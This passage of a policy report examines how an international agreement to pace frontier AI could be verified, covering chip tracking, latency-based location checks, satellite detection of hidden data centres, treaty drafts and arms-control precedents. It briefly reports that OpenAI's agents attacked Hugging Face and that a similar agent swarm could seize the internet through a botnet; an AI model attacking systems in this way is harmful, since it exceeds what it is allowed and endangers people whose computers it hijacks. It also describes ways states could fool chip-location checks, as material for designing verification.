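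Inspectors at these few companies could register each chip when it is made and follow it through testing, packaging and installation. Governments would normally refuse transfers to places outside the agreement and halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten say a secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today because it would be too large and complex. If tracking worked from the first day, inspectors would have to search only for chips that existed before the agreement.

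China is building its own supply chain. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia would still be far ahead, and it also gets more computing out of each gigabyte. But the industry makes millions of chips, and a hidden cluster might need only 10,000. Tracking would therefore have to include Chinese factories, which only the Chinese government can open to inspectors.

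### Is the chip where its owner says it is?

The United States already has a smaller version of this problem because it restricts where American AI chips may go. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (September 2026), Avellar and Grunewald proposed ten checks that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, could introduce within about a year. They suggested that these checks could later help to monitor an international agreement.

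| Check | In use already? | Rated effectiveness | Intrusive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Yes | High | Yes |
| Asking owners to send back random chips | No | High | Somewhat |
| Measuring how fast a chip responds | No | High | No |
| Remote video inspections | In similar form | Medium | Somewhat |
| Video tours directed by an auditor | In similar form | Medium | Somewhat |
| Stricter checks on customers' identity | Yes | Medium | No |
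| Audits of those identity checks | In similar form | Medium | No |
| Audits of the computing that cloud companies provide | No | Medium | Somewhat |
| Tracing export documents | In similar form | Low | No |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | In similar form | Low | No |

The ratings are the authors' judgments, not test results. A 2026 American indictment shows how even an on-site inspection could be deceived. Prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers to replace equipment that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore check that the machines run, in addition to checking labels and serial numbers.

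Requiring owners to send in randomly chosen chips would make this kind of fraud harder. The agency would pick serial numbers from a register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If an owner has secretly moved 10% of its chips abroad, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9³⁰). The disruption would be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 chips a year.

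The cheapest continuous check of a chip's location uses the speed of light. A server at a known location sends the chip a random message, which the chip signs with its secret key and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server there, too long to appear to be in Singapore.

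The delay measured from each server places the chip within a circle around that server, so the chip must be where the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses this overlap to reject false claims about a chip's location. In its test, one of 169 servers reported an impossibly short delay because its registered location was wrong, which shows why inspectors shouldn't rely on a single server.

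Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the system's chip software would cost less than $1 million and its servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing its own version. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

The "high" rating for this check, which uses reply times to estimate where a chip is, looks generous if the cheat is a government. An owner can hide a chip's location by slowing its replies. A fast private line can also make a distant chip look closer if inspectors allow for ordinary internet delays. A cheat could also take over one of the servers used in the check or tamper with the chip. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think current chips are probably not secure enough to prevent tampering. The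 check doesn't work while chips are in transit or in storage. If a registered chip stops replying, inspectors learn that it is missing but can't tell from the check where it went.

### How many chips can outsiders account for?

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had attributed 15.7 million of these to a particular company. Of the remaining 4.48 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of those, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

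Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns AI chips from sales, company disclosures and analysts' reports, not by tracking individual chips. Its figures exclude chips smuggled into China. A known owner could also move some of its chips to a secret site, either by choice or on a government's orders.

Far fewer chips have a known location. Koopmanschap and Barten put the share at 15%, which would be about 3 million of the 20.2 million, but that percentage is out of date. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which in November 2025 covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents then in the world. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI had located about 45% of global AI computing power by 6 November 2026, with a range of 30–78%. Most of the known sites are in the United States, where companies publish more.

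### What can satellites see?

Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports, building permits and satellite images. A large AI data centre usually has cooling equipment outside or on the roof, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three.

This works in China too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and other sources to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and uses 170 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* judged that one of the site's buildings was operating, partly because the moving cooling fans left coloured traces in an image from August 2026. But Huawei had not tried to hide the site.

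The smallest site that satellites can reliably find uses about 10 MW, enough for around 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Such a site often has large cooling towers that look odd next to a fairly small building. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. At 0.1 MW, 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container with no noticeable outside cooling.

The 10 MW figure comes from one study, in which a computer program recognised every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. Other researchers are more cautious. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrated on sites of at least 50–100 MW, because smaller ones may be inside existing buildings. Epoch AI says that it may miss sites below 100 MW, and that a standard Amazon data centre can hold tens of thousands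 of AI chips without obvious cooling equipment outside. The 10 MW figure is probably best read as what satellites can detect when nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

It is also hard to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds in satellite images, as Scher and Thiergart point out, so inspectors would have to visit the possible sites. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. If a team can inspect one a week, 26 teams could visit all 1,325 within a year. Inspecting the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW in the same time could take nearly 600 teams, and they would still miss any site that did not look like a data centre.

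Other kinds of evidence can narrow the search:

- Electricity records show a large, steady demand for power, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills have one too. The host can also generate its own power.
- Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but a government can close its airspace to them.
- Internet traffic reveals little, because the chips in a training run exchange most of their data inside the building.
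- Vibration sensors can help to confirm an underground site, but only if someone places them nearby.
- Suppliers of cooling and power equipment may have records of an order for an unknown site. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking declared data centres for hidden rooms.

One method may find a site that another misses. For example, a cluster hidden in an ordinary-looking warehouse might still use far more electricity than a warehouse normally would. Whistleblowers and spies can reveal sites of any size, but a smaller site has fewer people who might talk.

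### What could 10,000 hidden chips do?

Suppose a government hides 10,000 H100s, about as many as it could hope to keep from satellites without special effort. Running at 40% of their top speed, as in the earlier examples, they do

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second.

A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU's threshold, takes about 58 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit in the hypothetical rule, takes about 290 days. The table lists the times for other clusters and for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the strictest of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared.

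| Hidden H100s | Power | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 16 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 19 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 58 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 6 days | 29 days |

These are the longest times inspectors could have to find a run after it starts. If they need two months to notice a suspicious building, argue about access and get inside, the 58-day run would be over, but most of the 290-day run would remain. Building a large site gives them extra warning, but setting up a 10 MW cluster in an existing building may give very little.

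The warning time also affects whether cheating is worthwhile. Suppose inspectors and intelligence services have a 20% chance of finding the site in any month. They have about an 88% chance of finding it before the end of a 290-day run, but only about 35% for a 58-day run. In the earlier example with a prize of 10 and a penalty of 30, a 25% chance of timely detection was enough to deter cheating, so either run would give inspectors enough time. With a prize of 90, the chance had to be 75%, and only the longer run would be long enough. The real odds may be worse, because a site that inspectors miss in the first month is probably well hidden, and they may still be missing it in the ninth.

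Several things could shorten the warning. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process about twice as fast, so the 290 days could fall to about 145. If better algorithms also halved the compute needed for a dangerous model, the time would fall to about 73 days. A host that could train one model efficiently across many sites might also spread the chips over ten sites of 1 MW each, all too small for satellites to pick out.

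A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore looks roughly enforceable against a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, at least for now. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP does not, because a cluster of 1,000 chips could reach it in only a month. Supporters want the stricter limit because it would stop more dangerous models, but enforcing it would depend much more on whistleblowers and spies. A government that already has a capable model, perhaps a stolen one, could start automated research at a hidden site without training anything.

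### Research that needs eight chips

Better algorithms gradually undermine any limit on compute, so some supporters of a halt want to restrict the research that produces them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such restrictions, but does not decide what they should prohibit. Scher works at MIRI, which has long argued for a halt.

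Undeclared research can be very hard to detect. Scher cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or about one server. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world.

Undeclared chips and research are hard to find, but two things help. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to learn which are worth keeping. Few people also have the skills to advance the frontier, and Scher roughly estimates that there are tens of thousands worldwide.

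He lists 28 measures in four groups and ranks them informally within each group. Some measures, such as educating researchers, support verification but are not checks themselves.

| Target | Measures | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Protecting and paying whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Declared companies and researchers | 12 | Having AI review their code | Secure workplaces without personal devices |
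| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods | Letting chips run only approved models |
| Spread of AI models and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can automate research | Keeping existing algorithms and data secret |

Scher thinks the most effective ways to find secret projects would be whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work, both of which governments could use immediately. One model is the whistleblower programme run by the SEC, the US financial regulator. It gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties the SEC collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An international programme might also have to offer asylum to a whistleblower's family.

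A company could have five employees from different divisions sign a statement that it does no banned research. This would cost almost nothing, but it wouldn't stop a competent cheat. International search warrants would be more useful, though they might go unused. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection in another member's territory, but none has ever done so.

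The checks on declared chips need the most development. To allow only approved models, inspectors would need chips that can prove which model they are running and a reliable way to show that a model can't do banned research, but neither exists yet. Checking what people ask AI systems to do would give high confidence only if it covered almost every relevant cluster, because running a model takes relatively few chips.

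Checking large training runs for new methods looks more promising. A secret team could develop an algorithm on eight chips, but it would want a large cluster to get the full benefit, and inspectors would already be monitoring most large clusters. If a run's code used a method that nobody had published or declared, inspectors could ask where it came from. The check can't catch a team with its own large secret cluster, but it would stop other teams from using their discoveries at full scale.

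### What would this cost researchers and everyone else?

Many of the 28 measures would be familiar to people who work on nuclear weapons. Inspectors could read researchers' code, record what they do on their work computers, interview them and review their papers before publication. Governments could also use lie detectors, although scientists have not established that these work for screening. Computer scientists are used to sharing code openly, so these measures would be a very large change for many of them.

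The burden depends mostly on what the agreement bans. A rule against new ways to train frontier models might affect a few thousand people. A vague rule against research that could improve AI might affect universities, hobbyists and people who work on ordinary software. Scher's widest estimate of how many people might be relevant is tens of millions, which includes all software engineers. He expects criminal penalties to cut frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. Penalties that strong would probably also deter people from legal work that resembles the banned research, including some safety research.

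People who do no AI research would lose some privacy too. To detect banned research by AI agents, software would have to scan requests to AI models and the models' answers. Many companies already do this to catch misuse, but under an agreement they would also have to prove to foreign inspectors that they were scanning everything.

Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression, suppressing legitimate research or spying on people. He proposes automated checks that pass only suspicious cases to a human, and search warrants approved by an international judge appointed with the host country's consent. Those safeguards would help where courts are independent, but elsewhere a government could accuse a critic of banned research and use the agreement as its excuse.

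An agreement could protect much of researchers' privacy by not monitoring them and by checking only large training runs for new methods. Inspectors would miss small secret experiments, but they are unlikely to find most of those anyway. Automation strengthens the case for this narrower approach because once secret projects no longer need rare human experts, monitoring researchers would uncover far less secret work while invading their privacy just as much.

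## What new institutions and treaties have been proposed?

Think tanks, AI company staff and advocacy groups, rather than governments, have written the most detailed plans for putting such checks into an agreement. The plans range from having governments only talk and do research together to banning the training of any new model close to today's frontier.

### Preparing without promising anything

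Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* in response to the July letter. They looked for measures that would be worth taking even if automated AI research and its dangers turned out to be unlikely, and ruled out any that would systematically put careful companies or countries at a disadvantage. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides.

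Two recommendations from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, concern diplomacy. The United States should use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. Countries with national AI institutes should collaborate on similar guidelines and on verification technology. If pacing became necessary, governments would set thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. Once a threshold was passed, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

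MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the two countries to exchange good technical practice on problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems. The exchange would involve no negotiation and would leave out export controls and access to American models. The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to go further. It did not expect a treaty, but thought the two sides should explicitly begin to discuss how to moderate the speed of AI development.

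This preparation would not require a new body. Governments would not be promising to limit anything, so there would be no commitments to inspect or violate. That makes preparation easy to accept, but preparation alone restrains nobody. Its main value is in building and testing the verification technology that all the stricter proposals still need.

### Two countries first

Dean Ball of OpenAI said in a comment reproduced by Mowshowitz that the United States and China are "all you'd need to begin with" for an AI slowdown. He said countries that would obviously be swayed by such a commitment could join at the same time. He did not say what would trigger a slowdown, and said he did not know whether or when one would be necessary. In an interview with The Wire China, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby also took the Cold War nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow as his model.

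A deal between two governments is simpler to negotiate than one among 190, and it suits Trump, who prefers to bargain with Xi directly. But it would not hold for long on its own. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if both countries paused without getting others to comply, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Those estimates are rough and more than a year old, but a two-year head start would at least give the two governments time to bring others in.

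Dodge and Hochberg (2026) object that China wants arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. In their view, American companies would largely obey a treaty because the courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. Their argument includes no direct evidence of that intention, but the legal systems do differ. A lawsuit, a journalist or an employee who quits could reveal a violation in the United States. American inspectors in China could count on much less help of this kind, so they would need better technical checks than Chinese inspectors would need in the United States.

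### Dario Amodei's three steps

Anthropic's chief executive signed the July letter, which asked only for the option of pacing. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that it was time to use that option. His two reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

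Amodei had thought that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He thinks today's models can teach them a great deal, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
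2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He called a pause in training models both infeasible and undesirable.

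The embedded evaluators verify the first two steps, so a company that broke its commitments would at least risk exposure. The third step needs different checks, because the Chinese government has little reason to trust evaluators that an American company invited.

The plan also has a political problem, because it asks China to accept a slower pace while the United States works to keep it behind. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop Chinese developers from stealing American models or training on their outputs without permission, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In the pausing model described earlier, the state that is behind has the stronger reason to race when its rival slows down. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's development and exclude it from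 AI governance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Even so, Amodei had moved some way towards cooperation with China since June, when he still described international cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Alberto wrote that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the plan, while Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that competition was making AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially on the advice of a man whose company was winning the race and preparing to go public.

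### A new body with powers of enforcement

In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, and on strong ways to enforce those limits. Weeks before the deadline, governments had not reached such an agreement.

The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece published after Amodei's essay, similarly argued for binding rules and an international enforcement body. Companies would begin with voluntary pledges and independent evaluations. A slowdown would come first, to allow time to develop checks against secret development, independent tests for dangerous capabilities, and shared monitoring of incidents.

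That order is risky because, as in the prisoner's dilemma, a slowdown that nobody can yet verify gives each side a reason to cheat. It could work if both governments already feared a race more than losing one, or if the first slowdown were so short that cheating gained little.

Enforcing rules against the United States and China would also be difficult. A new body could inspect their data centres if they let it in, but it could not fine them or arrest their officials, and either country can veto sanctions in the UN Security Council. The body's most useful power would probably be to publish credible findings that other governments could respond to.

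### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, followed it with *AI 2040*, a recommendation in the form of a story. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI becomes the central issue of the 2028 US election, and an international agreement follows in 2029. Countries then share data on AI research and keep AI at about the level of top human experts until 2035. They hold it there until 2040 while researchers work on making stronger systems safe.

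The two governments would regulate frontier development jointly so that neither had to worry about the other cutting corners, as Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* explained. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, called this joint regulation essential to the plan. The rest of the world would still change very fast. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

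Plan A would be less vulnerable to a small secret project than a complete halt. Legal developers would keep strong models and most of their chips, so a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would add little to what a country already had openly. If the world had dismantled its chips, the same cluster could be decisive. But under Plan A, either government could leave the agreement and start racing almost immediately. The main deterrent to cheating is therefore the fear that the other would do the same, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

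The date is harder to defend. If Amodei is right about what agents could do by the autumn of 2027, an agreement in 2029 would come too late to prevent it.

### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote their proposal as a treaty with a commentary on each article. The treaty would halt work towards superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until people can build it safely. That could take decades. The halt would begin when enough leaders were convinced of the danger, and Scher and colleagues concede that too few are convinced now. They don't tie the halt to a dangerous test result, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

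Under Article I, countries promise not to build superintelligence or allow anyone in their territory to do so. They also promise not to obstruct reasonable measures against countries that don't join. Article II treats any training that breaks the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what a developer intended.

Article III creates an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, and a technical body to run the system. The council decides by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

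Articles IV and V contain the main limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Code and data open to inspection; only listed methods; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for work such as medical technology |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |
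| Owning chips equal to 16 H100s or fewer | Generally no declaration |
| Owning a larger cluster | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

The training limit is a hundred times lower than the one in the hypothetical rule used so far. The limits on training and cluster size are meant to work together. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed with 8-bit numbers need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a group with an undeclared cluster of the permitted size could break the ban only very slowly.

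Countries would have 120 days to find and register every larger cluster, then update the register at least every 90 days. They would normally give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips. Article VI extends the tracking to factories. It stops production wherever inspectors can't track the chips, and it lets the council cap the world's annual output. Other articles cover monitoring the chips' use, restricting research, protecting whistleblowers and settling disputes.

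The proposal restricts research because better algorithms would weaken its limit on chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about two chips after two years to give the same protection (16 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.8). A single invention can also provide roughly two years of ordinary progress at once. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

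Even with a ban on research, the draft relies on checks that may not work. At the speed assumed for the 16 chips, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, and satellites are unlikely to find a site that small.

The voting rules are another weak point. The council needs consensus to act, including to approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites. Read literally, this rule would let the United States or China block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Countries other than the United States and China would have less say under the proposal. A French university would need permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector to train a medium-sized model, though France would have no vote on the rules.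 The paper expects other countries to join once they understand the danger, or in return for security and access to AI, and proposes sanctions if that is not enough.

If a country broke the agreement, the others would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They could then use other means to disrupt its work, which seems to allow sabotage or a military attack. Keeping chips at known sites would make them easier to disable. Such a threat might deter a small country, but it is hard to believe when the violator is the United States or China, because both have nuclear weapons. For them, the realistic penalty is again a return to racing.

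Scher and colleagues propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. Countries could also register chips in stages, for example by declaring sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. This would match the inspectors' growing capacity, but it would also give a government more time to hide its smaller clusters. The agreement's first stages closely resemble the preparation that Fist and colleagues recommend, so people who disagree about a halt could support the same work for the next few years.

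### What CERN and the IPCC can teach

Advocates of all these plans borrow from older institutions. Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent shows an arrangement is possible, not that it would work for AI.

Some researchers have proposed a joint global AI project modeled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European governments founded in 1954. CERN succeeded because physicists needed machines that no single European country wanted to pay for, and because the results had little immediate commercial or military value. Its convention excludes military work and requires CERN to make its results public. AI is also expensive to develop, but private companies are already paying for it, and publishing the weights of a dangerous model would defeat the project's purpose.

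A CERN for verification makes more sense. Rivals need network taps, sensors and secure chips that both sides can examine, so an open design is an advantage. Countries with little computing power could contribute too. That includes most countries, since the United States has roughly 75% of global AI computing capacity and China has 15%, according to The Korea Times.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, reviews published research and does none of its own. Governments approve its summaries line by line, so they can't easily disown the findings later, but a full round of reports takes five to seven years. The two international scientific reports on AI already do a similar job every year, but they lack the IPCC's access to evidence. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, while most of the evidence about unreleased AI models belongs to the companies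 training them.

### Bans with and without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Governments spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories.

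This is the best historical support for Dodge and Hochberg's suspicion, though it concerns a different government. A promise not to do certain AI research would be about as hard to verify as the ban on biological weapons, because in both cases small teams can do the work with ordinary equipment, and much of the same work has legitimate uses. A limit on large training runs would be much easier to verify, since they need thousands of specialised chips.

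The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows that inspectors can work inside private companies. Its members passed laws requiring their chemical industries to file declarations and admit inspectors, who follow procedures for protecting trade secrets. Countries declared 97 production facilities, and by 2023 the United States had destroyed the last declared stockpile. The main failure was Syria, which joined in 2013 and gave up the weapons it declared, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017.

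Like chemical companies, AI companies are private and make products with mostly peaceful uses. But governments gave up little when they signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, because by the 1990s most armed forces no longer thought chemical weapons were worth much, whereas few governments think the same of AI.

### Nuclear inspectors and the superpowers

People who propose an international AI agency usually take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. It monitors more than 700 declared facilities under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. Its inspectors can do this because a nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, materials that are difficult to make and that inspectors can easily weigh. The treaty is generally credited with limiting the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining, and North Korea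 did so after leaving. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors who were visiting its declared sites, and the agency learned the programme's full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991.

AI chips are a similar bottleneck, since few companies can make them. However, the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls to a third every year, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, and a thief can copy a model's weights but not plutonium. The bigger difference is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep their weapons and concentrates inspections on everyone else, whereas a pacing agreement would have to inspect the leaders in AI first.

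The arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union did limit the two leading nuclear powers. The first, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers, which each side could count with its own satellites. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles added inspectors, who could weigh vehicles leaving a former missile factory and sometimes X-ray them. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years.

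These treaties worked for two reasons. Launchers were large and belonged to governments, so they were fairly easy to count. Each side also had enough weapons to retaliate even if the other cheated for a while, so late detection was dangerous but not fatal. The largest AI data centres are at least as visible as missile silos, but late detection may be more dangerous with AI, because a country that secretly automates its research could be far ahead by the time anyone finds out.

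The superpower treaties also lasted only as long as both sides wanted them. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it, and the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons expired in February 2026. The two sides had taken 15 years to go from monitoring each other by satellite to admitting inspectors. A staged agreement on AI would probably have to reach inspections much faster, since AI companies expect to automate much of their research within a few years.

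## What would a larger US role require?

A staged agreement on AI could start from what the United States already has: a small testing office, a voluntary accord with six companies, a new task force and strong export controls. These are almost enough for joint research and testing. The government would probably need a new law to make companies report large training runs. Inspections would also require far more money and staff, and Congress would have to allow foreign officials into private data centres.

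### A testing office with $10 million a year

CAISI signed new voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it model versions with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments with experts from other agencies, which few outside evaluators could do.

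CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). If an engineer costs $300,000 a year with overheads, the whole budget would pay for 33 engineers and leave nothing for computing. CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April one director lost the job within days of starting, and his successor resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, was still filling in as director.

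In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, proposed that Congress make CAISI permanent, fund it properly, let it hire quickly at competitive pay and give it access to classified computers. Once CAISI was ready, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. A government that disliked the tests could therefore make them ineffective by underfunding CAISI.

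### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fits on one page. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promised four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems;
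- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three.

Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the Accord sets no common test and gives the government no role in appointing auditors. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits. The Accord is not legally enforceable, but the law firm Arnold & Porter argued in *What’s In A Name?* (2026) that such promises can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign.

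The signatory companies met officials on 3 December. They committed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to write their own minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same day, CNA reported.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to make recommendations. They are therefore due around 12 February 2027. The Force has also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one vice chair, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, is to build a system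 for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

The Force itself cannot compel companies to do anything. Its charter reportedly includes the question of whether the law should require companies to report such incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Another vice chair, Scott Kupor, said the government would not simply wait for companies to vouch for their own work. He opposed a broad slowdown, though, because there was "no magical kill switch" that would also stop America's adversaries, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. A verified agreement would address part of his objection, which is to the United States slowing down alone.

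### Export controls on chips and finished models

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic models, which shows that the controls can apply to finished models as well as chips. Officials can also act quickly, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the public consultation and court review that slow down other federal rules.

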